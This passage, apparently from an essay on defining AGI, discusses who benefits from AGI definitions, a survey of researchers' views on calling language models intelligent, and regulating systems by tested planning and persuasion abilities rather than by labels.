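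This argument has higher stakes than the one about the paperclip maximizer, because companies, investors and governments already use the term AGI. Whoever defines it decides when a company can say it has built AGI, and that claim can raise the company's value, trigger regulation or change its rights under contracts. Aguilera Briones considers a definition less suitable as a public standard, though not necessarily wrong, when its author profits from it, much like a safety rule written by the firm that has to obey it. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends recording who wrote each definition, who gains from it, who decides whether a system meets it and who may revise it.

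Researchers' use of "intelligent" also seems to vary with their aims. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* reports that the researchers it surveyed were generally sceptical about calling current language models intelligent, though less so about future systems based on similar technology. Those who said their research goal was to create intelligent systems were more likely to call the current ones intelligent. They may have been judging their own field too favourably. But people who already thought such systems intelligent might have been more likely to choose that goal, or the two groups might have meant different things by the word.

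Many arguments about AGI are only partly verbal, since people also disagree about facts, such as how many jobs the systems can do. Omar and Ruth agree on the facts, but one of Aguilera Briones's conclusions applies to their argument too. People have to agree on a definition before they can apply a contract or law that mentions AGI, but they can study how systems behave and what risks they pose without using the label. Omar and Ruth could both vote for a law that left out the word "intelligent" and regulated any machine that passed certain tests of planning and persuasion, whatever its goals.
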